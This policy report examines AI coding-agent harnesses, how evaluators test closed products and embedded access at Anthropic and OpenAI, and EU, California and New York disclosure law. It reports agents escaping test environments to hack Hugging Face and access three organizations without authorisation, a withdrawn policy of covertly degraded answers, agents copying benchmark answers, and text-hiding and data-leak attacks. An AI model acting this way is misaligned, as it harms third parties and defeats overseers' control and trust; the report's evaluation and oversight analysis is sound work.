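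Users of an open harness can delete the code that fetches remote instructions and compile the program themselves. Most people install the version the company compiled, and they can't easily tell whether it matches the published source. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build*, the front page of the agent's repository, explains that the company periodically copies the code there from a private repository. A file records which private version each copy came from. This helps readers date the code, but they have to trust that SpaceXAI compiled its program from the same version.

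A digital signature does not settle this either. When Thereallo's findings became public, *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* confirmed that Claude Code carried Anthropic's valid signature and matched the file on npm. That ruled out a fake copy made by someone else, but it did not show what source code Anthropic had used. Showing that requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the same file as the company's release. Without one, the safest option is for users to compile the program themselves, as SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) invites them to do.

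An auditor cannot learn about changes to the model's own behaviour from the client, even a perfectly matched one. In June 2026, Willison (2026) criticized an Anthropic policy under which a model would have deliberately given worse answers to some questions about AI research, such as the design of specialized chips, without telling the user. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers objected. Users of an open harness would have received the same altered answers as everyone else and found no trace of the policy in the harness's code.

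### Does secrecy make a harness safer?

One argument for keeping a harness closed is that attackers cannot study its weaknesses. The opposing argument is that an open harness has more readers, who can find and report flaws before attackers use them.

Outsiders have found flaws in Anthropic's products without needing the source code. *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that an early version of Claude Code did not filter certain formatting codes, which an attacker could use to hide text from the user. In July 2026, Ayush Paul got Claude's chat product to leak personal details through its tool for reading web pages. Anthropic said it had already found this flaw itself, and then fixed it, according to Willison.

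AI has also made closed programs easier to read. Each time a Claude Code user called matheusmoreira installs a new version, he asks Claude to reverse-engineer it and look for changes to the prompts. An attacker could do the same. Anthropic's terms forbid reverse engineering, but the ban is more likely to deter a professional auditor than a criminal, so closing the source may put honest researchers at a disadvantage.

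The permission flaw found after the March leak supports both arguments. Antunovic warned that attackers had learned from the leak where to look, but the leak also let an outside researcher find the flaw. Whether such a discovery helps users depends on who makes it first and how quickly the company responds.

Open code may still not be read carefully. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* found that the Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode projects typically reviewed a proposed change in under four hours, and that OpenCode had almost 4,000 unresolved user reports. Grok Build's first public release contained about 845,000 lines of code, far more than a volunteer is likely to read. Members of Anthropic's Claude Code team told Willison that people still review critical changes, but that the team increasingly relies on automated review for less sensitive parts.

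Codex has had serious flaws too. *Do Not Blow Your Cover*, by ppb1701, reports that researchers found one in December 2025 that could have exposed users' GitHub login tokens, and that OpenAI fixed it in February 2026. ppb1701 does not say whether the flaw was in the open client or in one of OpenAI's closed services, so the case is weak evidence about the value of open code. Counting reported flaws would not show whether open code is safer, because a project with more readers may have more flaws reported without being less safe.

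Add-ons need a separate check in both kinds of harness. Someone who installs a skill or plugin in OpenClaw or Claude Code gives the agent instructions, and sometimes code, from another author. An auditor could read every line of OpenClaw's source code and still miss a malicious add-on, because the harmful instructions would be in the add-on's own files.

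## How can independent evaluators test a product with closed orchestration?

Outside evaluators can run a company's model in their own harness, or run the finished product in a controlled environment. A few can also work inside the company. These methods measure different things. Results from a closed product are easy to misread because outsiders cannot tell how much came from the model and how much from the software around it.

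### What is the evaluation measuring?

Testing several models in one common harness shows which model does better under equal conditions, but each score applies only to that harness. Readers may take the score as a guide to a closed product because they cannot look up what the product adds. This can mislead them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench in the CORE-Agent harness but 78% in Claude Code.

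Testing the finished product, with its own prompt, tools, permission rules and default settings, shows what customers can expect. But evaluators can easily credit or blame the model for something the harness did. A refusal might come from the model's training or from a sentence the company's server added to the prompt. The result also goes out of date when the company changes the harness or a remote setting.

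An evaluator may instead want to know the most that a model can do in the best harness anyone has found for it. Searching for this level of performance is called capability elicitation. It matters most for dangerous abilities such as hacking, because a determined attacker would not stop at the default settings. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI bodies, gives outside evaluators specific guidance on elicitation. The result is always a lower bound on what the model can do, since a better harness may exist. Comparisons of the same model in several harnesses give little support for assuming that the company's own harness is the best one for a closed product.

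Elicitation can involve removing safeguards. OpenAI (2026) wrote in August that some cybersecurity tests use lowered safeguards to measure a model's underlying capability, "not how models ordinarily behave in publicly available deployments". It was responding to incidents at two outside testing partners, whose test set-ups had let models act beyond the intended boundaries. Those incidents are evidence about what the models can do and how risky such tests are, but they provide little evidence about an ordinary session in Codex.

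METR measured Opus 4.5 in the ReAct harness and GPT-5 in the Triframe harness. Its preliminary measurements suggest that each model did better in that harness than in the other. The two scores therefore come from the better of the two harnesses for each model rather than from a shared harness.

The methods also differ in what evaluators can pin (keep the same from one run to the next), log and repeat:

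| Method | What evaluators can pin | What they can log | What others can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own harness | The harness, prompts and tools, plus the model if its weights are open | Everything the harness sends and receives | The full test, as long as the same model is available |
| Closed product in a test environment | The client's version and any settings the evaluator can reach | Model requests, replies, commands and changed files | The test, if the same client is available and the servers have not changed |
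| Work inside the company | Particular models and training checkpoints | Whatever internal records the company provides | Very little without the same access |

### One test system for many models

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is the best-known attempt to compare models on equal terms. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) explains that published scores were rarely comparable. Earlier researchers had tested four or more of the paper's models with the same agent harness on only two of its nine benchmarks.

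HAL's software, which Kapoor and colleagues call an "evaluation harness", is a test system that runs agent harnesses. To be tested, an agent harness needs one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL supplies the tasks, runs the agent (on the evaluator's own computer, in a container or on a cloud machine) and scores the answer. A translation layer lets one agent harness call models from different companies. HAL also records every model call, with its tokens and cost.

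The system can use hundreds of cloud machines at once, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The team tested nine models on the nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

The logs were as useful as the scores because they showed problems that the scores alone would have hidden. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs from four benchmarks and found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, instead of solving the task. Others had paid for flights with the wrong credit card. The search also uncovered leaked test data in one of the customer-service harnesses, so the team discarded that harness's results.

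An evaluator who controls the whole harness still cannot keep a closed model from changing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers changed a model's weights without notice but kept its name. Resellers such as OpenRouter could also supply quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely. When OpenAI stopped accepting one setting for two of its models, several agent harnesses broke.

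The HAL team designed it on the assumption that a model's results would not depend heavily on the harness it ran in. They began to question this when Opus 4.5's score jumped with Claude Code. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, they wrote that they were considering whether to look for harnesses that suit particular models and ask outsiders for suggestions. They also urged AI companies to name the harness behind each score they publish, which most companies did not do.

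Matching harnesses to models would make HAL less likely to underrate a model, but it would also change what the leaderboard measures, because models whose harnesses had received weeks of expert attention would have an advantage. Opus 4.5's result improved because an outside researcher tried a different harness, and nobody knows how many other entries would have improved with the same attention. Publishing two scores for each model, one from the common harness and one from the best harness found, would keep the two measurements separate.

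The common harness is also still useful. Claude Opus 5.5 did about equally well on coding tasks in three very different harnesses, so the problem that HAL found does not affect every strong model. METR has kept its own harnesses and expects to compare them with the companies' products occasionally as new models come out.

### Running the closed product in a test environment

Evaluators can test Claude Code without its source code by running it inside Inspect, an open-source evaluation system from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* describes a package of wrappers, small programs that connect coding agents to Inspect. The package covers Claude Code and Codex, among others. A test runs as follows:

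1. The evaluator supplies the tasks, a scoring method and a sandbox.
2. The wrapper puts the product in the sandbox and gives it a task.
3. The product runs its own agent loop with its own prompt and tools. When it calls a model, a proxy server intercepts the request and passes it to Inspect.
4. Inspect forwards the request to the model the evaluator has chosen and returns the reply to the product.
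5. When the product stops, Inspect scores the result.

Every model request passes through Inspect, so the evaluator can read the system prompt, tool descriptions and conversation as the client sent them. Captured traffic doesn't show the harness's rules or anything the servers add later.

Two people who run the same script a week apart may test different versions of a product if the script doesn't specify one. Meridian Labs' *Codex CLI* explains that the wrapper downloads the current stable version of Codex unless the evaluator asks for another. tidyverse's *Agent solvers*, a guide for users of the R programming language, recommends naming a specific version to make a test reproducible.

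The wrappers change too, so an evaluator should record the wrapper's version as well as the product's. The inspect-swe package was at version 0.2.52 in May 2026 and had reached 0.3.2 by November 19 (Meridian Labs, *inspect-swe 0.3.2*, 2026).

A wrapped product differs slightly from the one customers use. Meridian Labs (2026) reports that it turned off telemetry by default in Codex and Gemini CLI. In one mode of the Codex wrapper, it also set Codex to run with full access to the machine and never ask for approval. Those settings are sensible for an unattended test inside a separate sandbox, but a test that uses them cannot show whether Codex asks for approval at the right moments or whether its own sandbox works. The guide to the Claude Code wrapper also lists options for adding to the system prompt, supplying extra tools and blocking existing ones, any of which could change the result.

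The proxy could also affect the product's behaviour. The hidden function that Thereallo found in Claude Code in June 2026 ran only when the program was connected to a server other than Anthropic's. An evaluator could check for such differences by running the same task once through the proxy and once in an ordinary session, then comparing the prompts. The transcripts that Claude Code now saves make this easier.

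Cutting off the sandbox's internet connection may not keep an agent offline. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* warns that web search, web page retrieval, code execution and remote MCP servers can all run at the model provider, outside the sandbox. An agent with web search could therefore find a published solution to a coding task even when the sandbox is offline. The evaluator can block these tools, but would then be testing the product without some of its normal features.

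METR used the Claude Code and Codex wrappers in its February 2026 comparison of those products with its own harnesses. The researcher looked for tasks on which the products did much worse than METR's harnesses, read the transcripts for technical faults, and corrected the scores where the grading was wrong. This check could only help the products, since it looked for cases where they had failed unfairly. They still showed no clear advantage, which makes the finding more convincing. The researcher also had a language model scan every run for cheating and reviewed the runs it flagged.

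Wrappers do not work for ChatGPT's agent or Manus, because their harnesses run on remote machines. An evaluator has to use these products as a customer would, and record the date, the subscription plan and whatever the interface displays. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every week could show that the product had changed, but not whether the change was in the model, the prompt or the orchestration.

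Deeper tests of remote products depend on the company's help. For ChatGPT's agent, OpenAI gave a panel of biology experts a model that ordinary customers can't use, one that answers any request, even a harmful one. The experts tried their own scenarios and judged how much the model would help someone with less experience, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

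### What developers disclose about their own tests

Outside evaluators usually have few published results to compare with their own. In the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for public information about 30 agents, including eight safety-related fields for each. They found none for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries (about 8%). Companies were much more willing to describe what their agents could do than how they had tested them.

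The Index has no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

Staufer and colleagues recorded information about each agent and left out features of the underlying model, so a company could have published a long safety report on its model and still have an empty entry for its agent. This is reasonable, because a safety test of a model doesn't cover the permission rules, memory or tools that a product adds. An empty entry means that the researchers found no public evidence of a test, though someone may still have tested the agent.

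OpenAI has acknowledged that testing methods had to change as models became agents. Its 2026 paper *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Such tests do not exercise most of a harness.

### Working inside the company

An evaluator inside the company could, in principle, examine the orchestration on its servers and anything else that outside tests can't reach. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests just before a model's release come too late to catch problems that arise in training or internal use. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs.

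In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had started receiving "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

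| Agreement | Access | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Anthropic's models, incidents, safety practices and risk management |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
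| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Approved staff for six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who analyse the internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |

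Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

#### Is product orchestration within scope?

None of the five agreements in the table focuses mainly on a commercial agent's harness. OpenAI's first assessments cover "models during training and internal use", according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI lists source code among the things assessors may see if their work requires it. An assessor could therefore ask for the code of a server that runs Codex, but OpenAI would decide whether to provide it.

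METR has a broader role at Anthropic and could examine Claude Code's orchestration if a particular risk depended on it, but that would still not test the product as customers use it.

Findings about internal use may not apply to customers. Anthropic makes builds of Claude Code for its employees with different instructions from the public version, so an evaluator who studied only those builds could miss a fault in the public version or report one that customers would never encounter.

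The agreements could let someone inside the company check whether the Codex harness on OpenAI's servers matches the public code, which outsiders can't do. That person could publish a yes or no without revealing any confidential code.

#### Who may redact the results?

The terms for evaluators are less restrictive than they were a year earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI reviewed and approved outside testers' publications. Excerpts from its contracts show that it treated the output of unreleased models as confidential.

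Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports. According to Сизов (2026) in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

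At OpenAI, Apollo Research may have to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

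Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction similar to the 2025 rule on unreleased models. It will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report which requests for further access OpenAI granted or refused. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

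Redaction can remove much of the evidence even when the evaluator is free to state its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it described in October. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what that evidence shows.

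#### Is this employee-level access?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

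OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work than an independent assessment, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

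Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman said, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An embedded evaluator can see far more than an outsider with a wrapper, but the outsider's findings are easier to check because anyone with the same version of Claude Code can try to repeat the test. When an embedded evaluator finds a problem, a public test that reproduces it would let others check the finding and see whether the company has fixed it.

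### A reporting template

A short record of the test conditions would help readers tell whether a score describes a model, a product or the best result anyone could obtain. Transluce plans to describe its access using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, but readers also need to know how each test ran. The template below does this for METR's test of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code:

| Item | METR's test |
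|---|---|
| Question | Does Opus 4.5 have a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct? |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.5; reasoning setting not given |
| Harness | Claude Code, through the Inspect SWE wrapper |
| Version | Not given for Claude Code or the wrapper |
| Prompt changes | Added messages stating how many tokens remained, except in one group of tasks |
| Remote settings | Not given |
| Token budget | 8 million; a further test used 32 million |
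| Retries | Repeated model requests that timed out |
| Human input | None during the tasks |
| Checks | Read transcripts of unusually poor results; scanned all runs for cheating |
| Result | Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of bootstrap samples |

METR reported more than many evaluators do, including small details such as which tasks ran without the token messages. The most serious gap is the missing version number. METR described the products only as "newer versions", so readers can't tell which version of Claude Code to use for a repeat test. This matters because even releases a day apart can behave differently, as the Qwen Code study found.

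With a version number, a reader could find the source code of the Codex client that METR tested. For Claude Code, the number would identify only a compiled program, which the reader could run again if Anthropic still offered it and its servers still accepted it. Even then, remote settings could give the program a different prompt. An evaluator can guard against this by saving the full prompt and tool list from at least one run of every test, and publishing them with the score where the product's terms allow it.

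## What does the law require developers to disclose about agent software?

Laws in the EU, California and New York require AI companies to make some disclosures, but these laws apply mainly to models, and none requires a company to publish its harness. Since August 2, 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to demand access to some agent software.

### Models and systems under the EU AI Act

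The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many applications (Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*). An AI system works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*). Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, treats models as components of systems. A developer has to add something else, such as a user interface, to turn a model into a system.

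By these definitions, Claude Opus 5.5 is a model and Claude Code is a system that contains it. A company that makes both, as Anthropic does, has to follow both sets of rules. OpenCode's developers make only the harness, so the model rules apply to whichever company made the model the user connects.

The boundary between model and system is less clear for software that runs on a company's servers. OpenAI's compaction service, for example, runs on the company's servers like the model but does part of a harness's work. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that regulators assign different duties to models and systems, although older definitions distinguish the two poorly for modern language models.

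### What companies have to document

| EU rules for | The public sees | Business customers see | Regulators can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | A summary of the training data | The model's abilities, limits and technical requirements | Documentation of training, testing and evaluation |
| Models with systemic risk | The same | The same | Also evaluation methods and, "where applicable", system architecture |
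| High-risk systems, from December 2027 | An entry in an EU database | Instructions for use | Full technical documentation, including software design and human oversight |
| Other agents | A notice that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Nothing specific | Whatever the responsible authority can demand |

The first two rows come mostly from Article 53 and its annexes. Providers of models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models, must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires regulators to keep trade secrets confidential, so the documents they hold do not become public.

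One line in Annex XI may apply to the harness. It requires providers of systemic-risk models to describe, where applicable, the system architecture and how its software components fit together. The annex does not define when this applies. The requirement could cover only the software that serves the model, or also the company's own agent products. Even if it covers those products, the description need not include source code or a list of permission rules.

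The rules for high-risk systems require developers to disclose much more about the software, but most coding agents fall outside them. A system is high-risk if it has a sensitive purpose, such as screening job applicants, or is a safety component in certain regulated products. A July 2026 EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for sensitive purposes, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

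### Does the open-source exemption cover a harness?

Article 53 exempts a model from the duty to prepare technical documentation only if the provider publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence and the model does not pose systemic risk. Publishing a harness does not qualify a model for the exemption, so OpenAI has the same duties for its GPT models as it would if Codex were closed.

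Another exemption covers open-source AI systems, which could include a harness connected to a model. It does not apply to high-risk systems, prohibited uses or the Act's labelling rules, according to INNOQ's restatement of the Act. Since an ordinary coding agent has few duties apart from labelling, the exemption saves its developer very little work. Under the Act's recitals, the open-source exceptions also do not cover components that a company monetizes, for example through a related paid service. This may exclude Codex, whose users normally pay OpenAI for the model.

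A harness developer could benefit more if another company builds the harness into a high-risk product. Suppliers of components for such products normally have to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. Article 25 exempts suppliers who publish their components under an open-source licence.

### Tools and outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, to show that they comply with the model rules. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to systemic-risk models "and not AI systems", according to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). But signatories accept that a risk assessment should consider the system architecture and other software around the model, as far as they can foresee it.

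Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to bring out a model's full abilities when they test it, for instance by adapting the scaffolding (the harness) and the tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that these methods must match both what potential attackers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. A company that sells a model mainly through a coding agent would have trouble meeting this standard if it tested the model only through a bare chat interface.

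For each systemic-risk model, signatories send a report that includes the system prompt to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules. Signatories also keep a description of how the model fits into AI systems, to the extent that they know, and provide it on request. OpenAI knows exactly how its models fit into Codex, so the Code supports the broader reading of Annex XI. The public receives at most a summary of the report, from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information.

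Appendix 3.5 of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires signatories to obtain independent outside evaluations unless their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. After release, signatories also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards. These provisions do not entitle evaluators to the harness's source code.

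### What the Commission can demand

The model rules began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains. The Commission now has one set of powers over models and another over some systems.

The European Commission can request documents about a model, then evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also require the company to turn off logging of what the evaluators do. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider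 any contracts they had with AI companies in the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research might find it harder to qualify because of their agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

These powers could cover orchestration code that runs on the same servers as the model, but a program on the user's laptop is harder to describe as part of the model or its hosting.

The Digital Omnibus fills much of this gap. It makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity CLI appear to meet this condition. The AI Office can order their makers to provide access to the systems and explain them, keep relevant data, and admit inspectors to premises in the EU. Companies that disobey can face daily penalties. National authorities generally still supervise harnesses that run an unrelated provider's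 model.

The AI Office can use these powers over AI systems only to enforce duties that the Act already imposes. It could order Anthropic to explain Claude Code's permission logic and still find no violation, because the Act imposes few duties for coding agents that are not high-risk. If the AI Office found a breach or accepted binding commitments, it would have to publish that decision, with protection for confidential information.

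### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their agents had left test environments that summer. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

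The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. To answer it, a company has to describe the software around the model, because the sandbox, network rules and permission checks determine what an agent can reach. In these incidents, though, that software was a test set-up and not necessarily the harness that customers use.

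Bloomberg reported that the European Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, though a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both companies could face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, it excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as having entered service. He added that the law was not written with such escapes in mind, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

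An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act while a model is being tested, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once the model escapes and affects the EU market. The Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU. The people who spoke to Bloomberg offered another theory, that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

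Scannell has the stronger case under the text if the model was not yet on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and these escapes were accidents. The Commission's position would be easier to defend if the model was already on the market, because the provider then had a continuing duty to manage its risks. If Scannell's reading prevails, companies will have no duty under the Act to explain how they contain unreleased models during tests.

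### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they say what kind of information they removed.

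The state's Office of Emergency Services receives further information in confidence. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and these summaries could describe the controls around a model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although some kinds of deception by a model count even if no one is killed or injured. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not have to be reported.

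Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended in 2026, it closely follows SB 53 and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act does not require a company to publish or file its harness's code, tool definitions or permission rules.

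Older laws can fill some of the gaps. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

### Example: a company changes its permission rules

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that runs on its own systemic-risk model. The agent has always asked the user before deleting files, but an update lets a classifier approve most deletions instead. The company has not changed the model.

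| Duty | Does the update trigger it? | Who would find out? |
|---|---|---|
| EU model documentation | Possibly, if the architecture description covers the permission system | The AI Office, if it asks |
| Safety report under the EU Code | Only if the change materially weakens the case that the model's risks are acceptable | The AI Office, and perhaps the public in summary |
| EU labelling rules | No | Nobody |
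| EU high-risk rules | No, because this is an ordinary coding agent | Nobody |
| SB 53 transparency report | No, because the model is the same | Nobody |
| SB 53 safety framework | Only if the company materially changes the framework as a result | The public, within 30 days |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |

The company could probably release this update without notifying anyone. A duty to notify would most likely come from the Code, which can require a new report when the way a model fits into AI systems changes materially. One rule about deleting files is unlikely to be material unless the company had relied on user approval to argue that the model was safe.

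The provider of an agent that screens job applicants, however, will have to document human oversight and keep the documentation current once the high-risk rules apply. An agent already on sale by then will be exempt until its design changes significantly. Replacing a person's approval with a classifier's could be such a change, and would then bring the whole agent under the rules.

If the new classifier later allowed serious harm, incident-reporting duties might apply, but regulators would then learn about the change only after the damage.

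### Should disclosure duties cover the harness?

Much of the case for wider duties rests on Apollo Research's point that risks come from a company's controls as well as its model. Signatories to the Code accept a similar principle when they agree to consider the surrounding software. The AI Agent Index also found that voluntary disclosure has left large gaps. The EU's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, has raised concerns that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report.

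EU lawmakers have recently given more weight to the cost of compliance. They justified the Digital Omnibus's delay to the high-risk rules by citing missing standards and the risk of much higher costs. AI companies also want to protect commercial secrets, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. Publishing permission code could also help attackers, as Antunovic warned after the Claude Code leak.

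The objections about secrecy and attackers are much stronger against publication than against confidential disclosure to a regulator. The burden of compliance is a problem for both. Harnesses such as Codex change so often that a duty to report every change would produce more filings than a regulator could usefully read. A narrower duty could cover only changes that remove a human approval step by default or let the company's servers add instructions to the prompt. It would have applied to the permission change in the example without requiring the company to publish any code.
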